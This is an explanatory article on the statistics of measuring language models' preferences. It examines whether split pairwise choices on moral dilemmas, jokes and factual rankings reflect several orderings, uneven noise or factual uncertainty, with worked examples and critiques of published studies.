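| Triangle inequality | At least 60% | Any mixture of rankings with fixed weights |
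| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% | A single ranking that the majority choices always follow |

Under the product rule, the odds multiply. The odds of A over B are 9 to 1 and those of B over C are 7 to 3, so the odds of A over C must be 21 to 1. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A's share against C to be at least the larger of A's share against B and B's share against C, and moderate stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least the smaller.

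Moderate stochastic transitivity implies both the triangle inequality and weak stochastic transitivity, but neither of these implies the other. The triangle inequality is the stricter condition in the table. But if A beats B and B beats C by only 70–30, the triangle inequality allows A's share against C to fall to 40 percent, while weak stochastic transitivity requires at least 50 percent. The opening example satisfies the triangle inequality but violates weak stochastic transitivity.

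This difference can help separate personas from noise. Suppose a model has one firm ranking, ABC, but sometimes answers at random, more often for some pairs than for others. A might then beat B in 95 percent of choices, B might beat C in 95 percent, and A might beat C in only 51 percent. The majority choices follow the ranking, so weak stochastic transitivity holds. But if a mixture of rankings produced the first two shares, A would beat C in at least 90 percent of choices. These shares therefore fit one ranking with uneven noise but not personas with fixed weights. The opposite is true of the shares in the opening example.

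With up to five options, a combination of shares fits some mixture of rankings if and only if it satisfies all the triangle inequalities. This is a weak test with only three options, because two-thirds of all possible combinations pass. With five options, only about 5 percent do.

This is no longer true with six or more options. The following numbers illustrate a counterexample from He and Natenzon. A chooser always picks A over C and F, B over C and E, and D over E and F. It picks C over D in 51 percent of choices, E over A in 47 percent, and F over B in 47 percent. A ranking that fits the fixed preferences can include at most one of these last three. For example, a ranking with C above D must also have A above C and D above E, which puts A above E. In any mixture of such rankings, the three shares can therefore total at most 100 percent, but here they total 145 percent. With suitable shares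 for the remaining pairs, this chooser still satisfies moderate stochastic transitivity, and therefore satisfies every triangle inequality.

The complete list of conditions for a mixture of rankings quickly becomes unmanageable as options are added. According to *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, there are 910 for six options and at least 488 million for eight. The triangle inequalities are only some of these conditions, so even if choices among the 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues compared satisfied all of them, that would not prove the choices came from a mixture of rankings.

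### One unpredictable option

A single set of scores can violate strong stochastic transitivity if the noise is larger for some options than for others, so a violation does not necessarily mean that there are several personas. For example, Thurstone's model produces a violation when options A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3.

| Comparison | Gap between the means | Standard deviation of the difference | Gap divided by standard deviation | Share for the first option |
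|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 92% |
| B over C | 1 | 3.04 | 0.33 | 63% |
| A over C | 2 | 3.04 | 0.66 | 74% |

Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least 92 percent of the time, but A does so only 74 percent of the time because C's utility varies so much that it sometimes exceeds even A's. C's utility could vary this much if the model sometimes finds C excellent and sometimes terrible.

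Moderate stochastic transitivity still holds, whatever the variances. The gap between A and C is the sum of the two smaller gaps, while the standard deviation for A and C is never more than the sum of the other two standard deviations. The ratio of gap to standard deviation for A and C therefore can't be lower than both of the other ratios. Here it is 0.66, which is above 0.33.

Chawla and colleagues say Thurstone's model must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but this is correct only if all the options have the same variance. Mazeika and colleagues used a version that lets the variances differ, so a violation of strong stochastic transitivity would not rule out their model.

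Strong stochastic transitivity can also fail because some pairs are easier to compare than others. He and Natenzon describe an experiment by Tversky and Russo in which people picked the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than each of two others, which had equal areas. People picked it 85 percent of the time against the one with a similar shape, but only 67 percent against the one with a different shape. When they compared the two smaller rectangles with each other, they picked each half the time. If similar options are also easier for a language model to compare, its choices could show the same pattern without any change of persona.

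### Which personas are behind the shares?

Even when a mixture fits the data perfectly, you usually can't tell from the shares which personas it contains. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 70–30. All three mixtures in the table produce these shares.

| Ranking, best first | Two opposed personas | Three personas | One firm ranking plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 70% | 40% | 50% |
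| A, C, B | 0% | 30% | 10% |
| B, A, C | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| B, C, A | 0% | 30% | 10% |
| C, A, B | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| C, B, A | 30% | 0% | 10% |

In the first mixture, the minority persona reverses the majority's ranking of every pair, while in the second, no persona holds that reversed ranking. The third describes a model that follows the ranking ABC in 40 percent of answers and picks a ranking at random in the other 60 percent. For each pair, this is the same as tossing a fair coin in 60 percent of answers, as in the noise example from the first section.

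The mixtures can't be told apart because there are more unknown weights than shares. Three options form three pairs, so there are three shares, but the options can be ranked in six ways and each ranking has its own weight. Because the weights must add up to 100 percent, five of them are unknown and the sixth follows from the rest. With five options, there are 10 shares and 120 possible rankings. Collecting more answers about the same pairs makes each share more precise but still leaves more unknown weights than shares.

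The opening example is an exception, because its shares add up to the limit of 2. A mixture can reach that limit only if every ranking in it agrees with two of the three preferences in the cycle, which leaves ABC, BCA and CAB. Only BCA puts B above A, so its weight must equal B's share against A, which is 30 percent. In the same way, CAB must have a weight of 30 percent and ABC a weight of 40 percent. Sampling error makes it impossible to confirm that a sum is exactly 2, and if the true sum were 1.98, other mixtures would also fit.

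Knowing which answers occur together in the same conversation would narrow the possibilities. If each conversation kept to one ranking, the model would choose both A over B and B over C in 70 percent of conversations under the first mixture, 40 percent under the second and 50 percent under the third. The caveat from the first section also applies, because the first answer in a conversation can influence the second.

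## Do the data favour several orderings or one noisy ordering?

Two 2026 studies tested whether a language model's choices fit one ordering of the options or a mixture of several. Chawla and colleagues found that several orderings often predict choices better than one. *Do large language models rank moral values?* reports that most sets of choices fit no mixture of orderings, while more than half loosely fit a single ordering. Both findings can be right, because Chawla and colleagues pooled answers over eight versions of each question and the other study tested each version separately. The data count against the explanation that each option has a fixed score and the noise is the same everywhere, but they don't establish that several orderings should replace it.

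### Testing jokes and moral dilemmas for strong transitivity

Chawla and colleagues gave seven open-weight models four tasks. Two of the tasks, on city populations and isotope half-lives, have correct answers. In the other two, the models chose which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice. The people come from the Moral Machine, a large experiment on moral dilemmas, and differ in traits such as age, profession and whether they are crossing legally.

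Each task has 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs. The researchers gave every model each pair in both orders and in four wordings, two of which assigned the model a role, such as professional comedian. They labelled the options with random letters, sampled several answers to each version and recorded the final choice after any written reasoning.

They first tested strong stochastic transitivity. After sorting the items by average win rate, they measured, for each of the 19,600 triples, how far A's share against C fell below the larger of A's share against B and B's share against C. In the previous section's example of one unpredictable option, where the shares are 92, 63 and 74 percent, the shortfall is 92 − 74 = 18 percentage points.

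Sampling error alone produces some shortfalls. To estimate this effect, the researchers simulated 1,000 data sets in which each pair's split depended only on the difference between the two items' average win rates. The real shortfalls were significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly all cases. They were also larger when the researchers analysed each combination of wording and order separately, so pooling over prompts can't explain the result.

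### Which single orderings does the test exclude?

The test by Chawla and colleagues is evidence against only some kinds of single utility, although they write that no single utility, "however noisy", can explain these violations. Their derivation assumes that A's share against B is f(θA − θB), where θ is an item's score and f is the same rising curve for every pair. This describes independent-noise models such as Bradley–Terry. It doesn't cover the two kinds of single ordering from the previous section that can violate strong transitivity: one with uneven noise, which Mazeika and colleagues fitted, and one in which some pairs are easier to compare than others.

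A cycle in the majority choices would rule out more models of a single noisy ordering, because even Thurstone's model with unequal variances doesn't allow one. Chawla and colleagues give an example from GPT-OSS 20B, which more often sacrificed a male athlete than a male executive, and a male executive than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. One triple picked out of 19,600 is weak evidence, since sampling error can easily create a cycle when some of the shares are close to 50 percent. The paper's tables of detailed results cover strong transitivity and the product rule, and choices can violate both without forming a cycle.

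In Singh and Davidov (2026), *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, a poor fit to a single scale likewise makes intransitivity likely but not certain. Singh and Davidov split preference strengths into a linear part, which follows one scale, and a cyclic part. Preferences become intransitive when the cyclic part dominates.

For example, suppose a scale puts A 0.85 logits above B and B 0.85 above C, so that A is 1.7 above C. A cyclic part of 0.5 adds 0.5 to each of the first two gaps and subtracts 0.5 from the third. The model then chooses A over B 79 percent of the time, and B over C equally often, but it chooses A over C only 77 percent of the time. This violates strong transitivity, although the majority choices still follow the order ABC. The majority choices form a cycle only if the cyclic part exceeds 1.7.

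The simulation also has a weakness, because a difference in average win rates doesn't always reflect the difference in scores. Suppose a Bradley–Terry model gives 48 items scores near 0 and the last two scores of 6 and 9. The item with 9 beats the item with 6 in 95 percent of choices, but both beat almost everything else, so their average win rates differ by only 0.02. Two of the items near 0 whose win rates differ by 0.02 would split about 52–48. The simulation has to give both pairs the same split. Chawla and colleagues say their approximation holds when the scores are close together, so for widely spread scores the p-values are only approximate.

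### How many orderings did the mixture model find?

To see whether several orderings could explain the violations, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models with a coin toss in each component:

P(A over B) = Σ π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^−(s_Ak − s_Bk))].

Here π_k is the weight of component k, α_k is the fraction of its choices that are coin tosses, and s_Ak is its score for A. Suppose both components toss a coin in 10 percent of choices. The first has a weight of 0.6 and puts A 3 logits above B, so it chooses A 91 percent of the time. The second has a weight of 0.4 and puts A 0.5 logits below B, so it chooses A 39 percent of the time. Together they produce a 70–30 split.

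As the example shows, a component can have graded preferences. Finding two components would therefore be evidence for two orderings, but not necessarily for two personas with firm preferences.

Many different mixtures of rankings can fit the same shares, as discussed in the previous section. This model avoids much of that problem by assuming that each component follows a Bradley–Terry model, so the components are only as trustworthy as that assumption. With five components, the most that the researchers allowed, the model has 254 free parameters to fit 1,225 shares.

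The researchers summarise the weights as an effective number of components, exp(−Σ π_k ln π_k). Two equal weights give 2, and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give 1.84. The table shows this number for the two tasks without correct answers. It also shows how much the average shortfall from strong transitivity exceeded the simulated shortfall, as a median over the eight combinations of wording and order.

| Model | Moral Machine: excess shortfall (points) | Moral Machine: components | Jokes: excess shortfall (points) | Jokes: components |
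|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 7.8 | 4.89 | 2.4 | 1.64* |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.6 | 3.86 | 1.2 | 2.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6 | 1.93 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.3 | 1.00 | 1.1 | 3.12 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 9.2 | 2.43 | 5.8 | 3.49* |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.9 | 2.81* | 3.8 | 1.88 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 8.6 | 2.85 | 1.7 | 1.00 |

An asterisk marks a fit that failed the researchers' convergence checks, so the fitting procedure may not have reached a stable answer. Without those fits, five models have more than one component on the Moral Machine and three do on jokes.

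The table shows no clear tendency for models with larger violations to have more components, as there should be if several orderings caused the violations. On the Moral Machine, Gemma 4 31B has a single component and still violates strong transitivity under every wording and order. The same is true of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.6 35B on jokes. In these cases the researchers' model includes only one ordering, so something else must cause the violations, such as uneven noise.

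DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 is also hard to interpret because it is close to the maximum of 5. A higher limit might have produced more components, or different ones.

Chawla and colleagues checked their method on artificial data with known components. With one component, the recovered scores matched the true ones almost perfectly. With five, the correlation was still 0.95, but the method underestimated the fraction of coin tosses. It failed when there were many components with similar scores and when most choices were coin tosses. The data came from a Bradley–Terry mixture, so the check can't show what the method finds when the choices come from one ordering with uneven noise.

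### Who gets sacrificed?

The human answers to the Moral Machine are a useful comparison because they came from many different people. Chawla and colleagues found three components in these answers. The largest, with 59 percent of the weight, protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. The second, with 26 percent, does roughly the opposite and protects doctors and executives. The third, with 15 percent, has no clear interpretation.

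Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembles the largest human component, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Gemma 3 12B has two components of similar weight, and neither resembles either of the two main human components. One protects pregnant women but sacrifices a child in a pushchair. The two Gemma models' overall rankings are almost uncorrelated (0.06).

A component that favours protecting pregnant women but sacrificing infants may be a previously undescribed moral outlook or an artefact of the fit. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the components independently. They suggest looking for matching themes in the models' written reasoning or matching patterns in their activations.

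The same doubt applies to the comparisons between models. For example, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 20B have dissimilar overall rankings, but some of their components agree. Two models with up to five components each have up to 25 pairs to compare, and a few are likely to look similar by chance.

### Does better prediction show that there are several orderings?

Chawla and colleagues also tested the models' predictions by dividing the pairs of items into five groups, fitting each model to four and predicting the shares in the fifth. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as both a standard Bradley–Terry model and one with added coin tosses. Its advantage was largest on the Moral Machine and on half-lives.

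The mixture can't have done better just because it has more parameters, since the test pairs weren't used to fit it. But on jokes it had little or no advantage, even though the fits had more than one component for five of the seven models. So an effective number of two or three doesn't guarantee that the extra components capture anything useful.

The mixture was also compared with only two models, both of which assume independent noise, an assumption the strong-transitivity test had already rejected. A mixture can outperform such models even if there is only one ordering. For example, the following mixture of two Bradley–Terry components gives the same shares as the previous section's single ordering with one unpredictable option, C.

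| Component | Weight | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C is excellent | 39% | 92% | 4% | 33% |
| C is terrible | 61% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Pooled share | | 92% | 63% | 74% |

A single Bradley–Terry model can't produce these shares, so the mixture would fit better, and this would look like evidence for two orderings. A fairer comparison would be with a Thurstone model that gives each option its own variance. If the mixture also predicted held-out pairs better than that model, the case for several orderings would be considerably stronger.

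Correlated noise causes a similar problem, which Chawla and colleagues list among their limitations. Suppose a language model's scores for all the executives rise together in some answers and fall together in others. This could reflect one outlook in which the value placed on executives fluctuates, or two outlooks that value them differently, and fitting the mixture model can't show which explanation is right.

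### Sixty separate sets of moral choices

*Do large language models rank moral values?* describes a test with fewer options and more exact measurements. The test covered seven moral principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. A one-sentence story illustrated a violation of each, such as a boy setting traps to kill stray cats. The model had to say which of two violations was morally worse.

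Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers took the stories from earlier research, grouped them into six blocks, from the most to the least severe, and presented each block in both orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each of five models. They read the choice shares from the first-token probabilities, with reasoning switched off, and checked each set against three conditions:

- A weak ordering requires one ranking that the model follows at least half the time on every pair.
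- A decisive ordering requires it to follow the ranking at least 90 percent of the time on every pair.
- A mixture requires some weighted combination of the 5,040 possible rankings to reproduce all 21 shares.

| Model | Sets that fit a weak ordering | Sets that fit a decisive ordering | Sets that fit a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
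| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All 60 sets | 36 | 8 | 13 |

The 36 transitive sets are far more than chance would produce. If the majority option in each pair were random, only 0.24 percent of sets would be transitive, or less than one set in 60.

Of the 60 sets, 13 fit both a mixture and a weak ordering, 23 fit only a weak ordering, and 24 fit neither. The clearest evidence for several orderings would be a set that fits a mixture but has cycles in its majority choices, as in the voting paradox, and none of the sets has this pattern.

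The mixture condition is strict, though. Suppose a model picks A over B 99 percent of the time, and B over C equally often. If its choices come from a mixture of rankings, it must pick A over C at least 98 percent of the time. A model that does so only 90 percent of the time fails, even though it follows one ranking decisively. At least three of the eight decisive sets failed the mixture test. The published results list only passes and failures, without margins, so some of the 47 failures may be small.

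### What happens when the order is reversed?

In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity block, reversing the presentation order changed the ranking of the principles or the triples that violated transitivity. This figure in *Do large language models rank moral values?* includes both tiny and drastic changes. In GPT-5.2's first block, authority and sanctity merely swapped places near the bottom. Grok's first block turned almost completely upside down:

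| Presentation order | Grok's ranking, worst violation first |
|---|---|
| Original | Liberty, physical care, fairness, sanctity, emotional care, authority, loyalty |
| Reversed | Loyalty, emotional care, authority, sanctity, fairness, physical care, liberty |

A preference for one position could have this effect. Suppose a researcher ranks the principles in a fixed list and always presents the higher one first, and a model always picks the first situation. The model's choices will match the list perfectly, and when the researcher reverses the order of presentation, the choices will match the list in reverse. Both sets of choices would count as decisive orderings, although the model chose only by position. The reversed ranking in the table is Grok's only decisive one, so even a set that passes the strictest ordering test may reflect position more than values.

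Averaging hides these reversals. When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, every model except Llama 4 fitted both a weak ordering and a mixture, even though none of Gemini's separate sets had fitted a mixture. These four models appear to share a moral hierarchy because their averaged rankings all put physical care first and loyalty last, but the averaged rankings of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok don't match any of those models' separate rankings. The paper makes the same claim about GPT-5.2, but its detailed results show that GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to its ranking in the fourth block, in both orders.

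The models may agree partly because of the stories. People had rated the physical-care violation as more serious than the loyalty violation in every block, so a model that ranked by severity alone would tend to put physical care above loyalty.

### Why do the two studies disagree?

Adding more components to a Bradley–Terry mixture can't fix the second study's failures, because the result still gives the same shares as some mixture of rankings. The previous section showed this for a single Bradley–Terry model and for a coin toss on every pair, and a weighted average of mixtures of rankings is itself a mixture of rankings.

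Every version of the model that Chawla and colleagues fitted therefore obeys the triangle inequality and all the other conditions on mixtures. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, 47 sets fail the mixture test, so no such model can fit them exactly, nor can a single Bradley–Terry model or Thurstone's model with independent noise. A mixture could fit them exactly only if the weights of its orderings changed from one pair to the next.

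Chawla and colleagues tested whether their mixture predicts better than a simpler model, not whether it fits exactly. A mixture can predict better and still be wrong. Suppose the true shares are 99 percent for A over B, 99 percent for B over C and 90 percent for A over C. Given the first two shares, Bradley–Terry predicts about 99.99 percent for A over C, while a mixture can predict as little as 98 percent. That is closer to the true 90 percent, but no mixture can match all three shares.

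Pooling also makes it easier for a mixture to fit, as the previous section showed. Chawla and colleagues pooled the wins for each pair over all four wordings and both orders for their mixture fits. They analysed each wording and order separately only for the strong-transitivity test.

A component could therefore represent a prompt wording. Suppose a model ranks jokes one way when it plays a professional comedian and another way when it doesn't. Pooling the answers to both prompts would then mix two orderings with equal weights, even though the model uses only one ordering per prompt. The effective number of components would be exactly 2, the value reported for GPT-OSS 20B on jokes. The match may be a coincidence, but the pooled counts can't rule out this explanation.

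Pooling choices across wordings can strengthen or weaken the apparent evidence for a single ordering. Suppose that under one wording A beats B in 90 percent of choices, B beats C in 60 percent and A beats C in 90 percent, which fits the order ABC. Under another wording the corresponding shares are 20, 90 and 0 percent, which fits BCA. The averages are 55, 75 and 45 percent, so in the pooled data A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a cycle that appears under neither wording.

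### Does the way of reading answers explain the difference?

First-token probabilities have no sampling error, so even a tiny violation counts. With sampled answers, small violations are hard to distinguish from sampling noise. If the true shares are 99, 99 and 90 percent, it takes about 70 answers per pair for the expected violation to reach two standard errors.

The two methods may also measure different things. Several of the models that Chawla and colleagues tested reason in writing before they answer, so separate runs could settle on different orderings. The models in *Do large language models rank moral values?* could not reason before answering, and the paper says that reasoning might change the result. Chawla and colleagues also used each model's default temperature, while the other team used 1. A temperature below 1 can make a mixture of one-letter answers violate the triangle inequality.

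*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, got the opposite result from sampled answers. They had ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 choose between gambles, using five sets of five gambles in six formats. Pooling the two presentation orders gave 20 answers per pair. They found substantial evidence against the mixture model in 10 of 300 cases, and the mixture was generally the best model for all but one Llama version.

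That is weaker support for several orderings than it seems. If a language model always picks the first gamble, pooling the two presentation orders gives a 50–50 split on every pair. Such shares lie well inside the range that a mixture allows, but at the edge of what any single weak ordering allows. The mixture model is also more specific, covering about 5 percent of possible combinations of shares, compared with 12 percent for weak orderings. The Bayesian method that Song and colleagues used favours the more specific model if the data fit it. So if a language model had no orderings and chose at random or always picked the same position, its choices would still count as evidence for a mixture of orderings.

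Mixtures of rankings can also fail to fit sampled answers. In *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) asked GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash to choose from 8,807 menus of Apple Watches. The menus drew on 18 watches and included every pair and every group of three. Each model answered 2,000 times per menu, with the watches in random order each time. For both models, the test rejected every possible mixture of strict rankings.

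Random ordering can't explain why the choices failed to fit a mixture. If they had fitted one under each order of the watches, their average would have fitted one too. First-token readout can't explain the failure either, because the researchers sampled the answers. But a mixture has to meet extra conditions when menus contain more than two options. For instance, adding a watch to a menu must never make another watch more likely to be chosen. The models may have broken those conditions while their choices between pairs still fitted a mixture.

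Chang and colleagues also measured each model's distance from the nearest mixture, which was 7.2 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 13.4 for GPT-6 Luna. The difference was significant at the 10 percent level. Measuring this distance for the 60 sets of moral choices would show whether a mixture could still describe the 47 failures well or whether no set of orderings comes close to explaining them.

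## Does a split show uncertainty about facts rather than a weak preference?

A language model with a firm preference can still split its choices if it is uncertain which option satisfies that preference. Suppose it always prefers to save more lives, and has to choose between two vaccination programmes without being told how many lives each would save. It gives programme A a 70 percent chance of saving more. If it then picks A in 70 percent of answers, fitting a choice model to those answers will give a utility gap of 0.85. This gap comes from uncertainty about which programme saves more lives, though it looks like a weak preference for A.

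If a model chooses programme A over programme B 70 percent of the time, we can't tell from that share alone whether it is unsure which programme saves more lives or is certain that A does but cares only slightly about the difference. Let b be the model's probability that A saves more, and suppose that the better programme saves n more lives than the other, whichever one it is. Choosing A instead of B then saves (2b − 1)n more lives on average. If each life adds v to the logit gap, A's log-odds are v(2b − 1)n, which must equal 0.85 for a 70 percent share. With n = 10, a model that is certain about A needs v = 0.085, and one that is 70 percent confident needs v = 0.21.

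Observing more choices does not automatically separate uncertainty about facts from a weak preference. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out that preferences that depend on the evidence in the prompt can produce the same choices as beliefs about what that evidence implies. They therefore assume that the value of an action depends only on the action and the true state of the world. Without some assumption like this, any pattern of choices fits a model that has no beliefs.

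### How does confidence turn into choices?

The example also assumed that a model with 70 percent confidence that A is better would choose A 70 percent of the time. A model trying to save the most lives would not do this. If the better programme saves the same number of extra lives whichever one it is, always choosing A is right 70 percent of the time, while choosing A in a random 70 percent of answers is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of the time.

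People often choose in this second way, which psychologists call probability matching. *Explaining Human Choice Probabilities with Simple Vector Representations* (2025) describes an experiment in which the better option won 75 percent of the time. Always picking it would have won 75 percent of rounds, and matching would have won 62.5 percent.

Language models seem less inclined to match their choices to the probabilities. Most models in *Do Language Models Mix?* almost always picked the likelier action even when the prompt told them to randomise, but this is weak evidence about how they act on their own confidence. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) comes closer to testing this. Across nine models, the share of choices going to the likelier option rose steadily with its probability given the evidence.

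Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured the link directly. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. From the answers they inferred one number z per case, the model's degree of belief, and fitted

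log-odds of the choice = α + β × log-odds of z.

If α is zero, the model is equally likely to choose either option when z is 50 percent. The slope β then works like the inverse of temperature in the earlier formula.

| β | A's share at 70% confidence | Confidence that gives a 70–30 split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.4% | 84.5% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 54% |

The weaker models' choices followed their beliefs only loosely. The stronger models came closer to following a threshold, almost always choosing one option when their belief was above a certain level and the other when it was below. So if a strong model with a firm preference splits 70–30, its confidence is probably much nearer to 50 percent than to 70.

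Written reasoning can also produce the same split. If 70 percent of runs conclude that A saves more lives, and every run picks the programme it judged better, A's share is 70 percent without any run matching probabilities. Smolin and Wilder found that runs reach different conclusions about facts. They had two models write separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then collected several probability estimates after each piece. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Such runs could look like a mixture of firm personas, even though they all share the same values.

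### Several orderings of cities and isotopes

Chawla and colleagues' tests on factual questions show that a gap in knowledge can easily look like a disagreement. The answers about city populations and isotope half-lives did not depend on taste, but the mixture Bradley–Terry model still found several components in many language models. The table shows the effective number of components.

| Model | City populations | Half-lives |
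|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.11 | 2.97* |

The asterisk again marks a fit that failed the convergence checks. On each task, four of the seven models had about two components or more.

The clearest case is Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States. Two of DeepSeek-R1's components, with 29 and 12 percent of the weight, rank it third of the 50 cities, almost level with New York, while the dominant component ranks it 41st. When Denver is compared with a city in the middle of the list, those two components favour Denver and the dominant one favours the other city. A researcher could mistake the resulting split for a weak or divided preference. Qwen 2.5 14B shows the same pattern for Louisville.

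Triples of cities that include Denver also violate strong transitivity more often than most, at a rate of 13.8 percent compared with an average of 5.7 percent given in the paper's main text. The appendix gives DeepSeek's overall rate as 42 percent, so the absolute figures are hard to interpret, but both parts of the paper identify Denver as unusually inconsistent.

Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion", meaning persistent errors about particular items rather than noise spread evenly across all items. They suggest that a model with partial knowledge of half-lives is split between several rankings, while a model with almost none settles on a single uninformative ranking. Having a single component therefore doesn't show that a model knows the half-lives. OLMo has only one component on that task, yet its excess shortfall from strong transitivity is 7.7 percentage points, the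 largest of any model. For five of the six models with figures for both tasks, the excess was larger on half-lives than on jokes.

The researchers attribute the components to conflicting values in the moral and joke tasks, and to confusion in the factual ones. They base that distinction on the subject of the questions, since the statistical model treats both kinds of data alike. Moral questions also depend on facts. A language model that always protects whoever has the most years left to live must guess how old an "executive" or a "doctor" is, and if its guesses varied, it would rank people in several different orders while applying a single value.

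The two Gemma models provide better evidence of divided tastes or values. Both have a single component on cities and on half-lives, but Gemma 4 31B has about three on jokes and Gemma 3 12B has about two on the Moral Machine. Neither model splits on every task, although the moral dilemmas could still involve factual uncertainty that the cities do not.

### Unsure which choice is best

Someone can know all the facts in a question and still be unsure what to choose. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, study people's doubts about which decision is best for them, given what they know. In one experiment, participants said how much a lottery ticket was worth to them, then how certain they were that their true valuation was within a $1 window around that amount. They expressed some doubt in more than 80 percent of these decisions, even though the chances and prizes were on the screen.

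People who reported more doubt also gave more variable answers when they saw the same problem again. Their valuations responded less to the chance of winning, as if they were settling for a middling answer. To test whether difficulty was responsible, Enke and Graeber wrote the probabilities as algebraic expressions or turned simple lotteries into lotteries with several stages. These changes increased doubt and made the valuations even less responsive. So a preference that is obvious in a simple format can look weak in a complicated one.

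A second line of research on people shows why choice frequencies alone can't answer this question. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that choosing A more than half the time does not prove a preference for A unless we make assumptions about the noise. Suppose that in 70 percent of answers a model estimates that A saves 10 more lives than B, and in the other 30 percent it estimates that B saves 30 more than A. It picks A 70 percent of the time, but its average estimate of A's advantage is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 lives, which favours B. Logit models and Thurstone's model exclude this case by assuming that the noise is symmetric.

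Alós-Ferrer and colleagues avoid the problem by using response times, because people tend to decide faster when one option is much better. In the example, the B answers would come quickly, since each reflects a large difference. For a 70–30 split, we can infer a preference for A from the data if, at every moment, the fraction of B answers already given is at most 7/3 of the fraction of A answers already given. A language model that answers with one letter does the same amount of computation for either letter, so it has no comparable response time. The length of its written reasoning could substitute for it, but only if the model reliably writes longer reasoning for closer decisions.

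In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), Nino Scherrer and colleagues gave 28 models clear-cut scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and ambiguous ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear-cut scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones, though some had clear preferences even in those. The two sets differed in the values at stake as well as in difficulty, so a split over a white lie could reflect conflicting values or doubts about the consequences.

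### When a model has the facts but doesn't use them

By 2026, researchers were measuring beliefs and choices separately. Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition, and in a separate conversation asked for a diagnosis. In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, the stated probability and the diagnosis together predicted the patient's true condition better than the stated probability alone. Adding the diagnosis reduced the prediction error by an average of 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout and by about 5 or 6 percent for the other models. A stated probability is therefore a useful guide to the inferences behind a model's choice, but it doesn't capture all of them.

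Conversely, a model can report a fact correctly but act against it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction but still chose it.

The researchers used probes to estimate what the model's activations contained about its position, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. Their belief-action gap is the value lost by making the chosen move instead of the best move under the estimated belief. Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the probes' estimates of the model's position became less precise. The improvement is therefore unlikely to come from better knowledge of its position. After reasoning, the inferred values predicted only 45 percent of new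 moves, with four moves to choose from, so these gap sizes are rough.

Okcu and colleagues also tracked which move the model favoured as its reasoning progressed. The favoured move changed 682 times, but at least one of six factual reports switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. So if a 70–30 split becomes 95–5 when a model reasons, we can't assume that the model has resolved a factual doubt.

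### Four ways to separate facts from preferences

The most direct remedy is to state the facts in the prompt. Some preference questions instead invite guesses. The prompt in *Incoherent Values?* describes the options as "observations about the state of the world" and asks which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. If one observation is that doctors cured 100 people of a disease, this also implies that at least 100 people had it, which may be worse news in a country where the disease is rare. A clearer prompt would specify how many people are sick in each country and what happens to them under each option.

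For the two vaccination programmes, the researcher can ask two versions of the question, one stating that A saves more lives and the other that B does.

| Source of the original 70–30 split | A's share if A saves more | A's share if B saves more |
|---|---|---|
| Firm preference for more lives, unsure which programme saves more | 100% | 0% |
| Weak preference for more lives, sure that A saves more | 70% | 30% |
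| Weak preference for A for another reason, such as its location | 70% | 70% |

The stated difference should be about as large as the one the model would have guessed. If the prompt says that A saves a million more lives, even a weak preference for saving lives will look strong.

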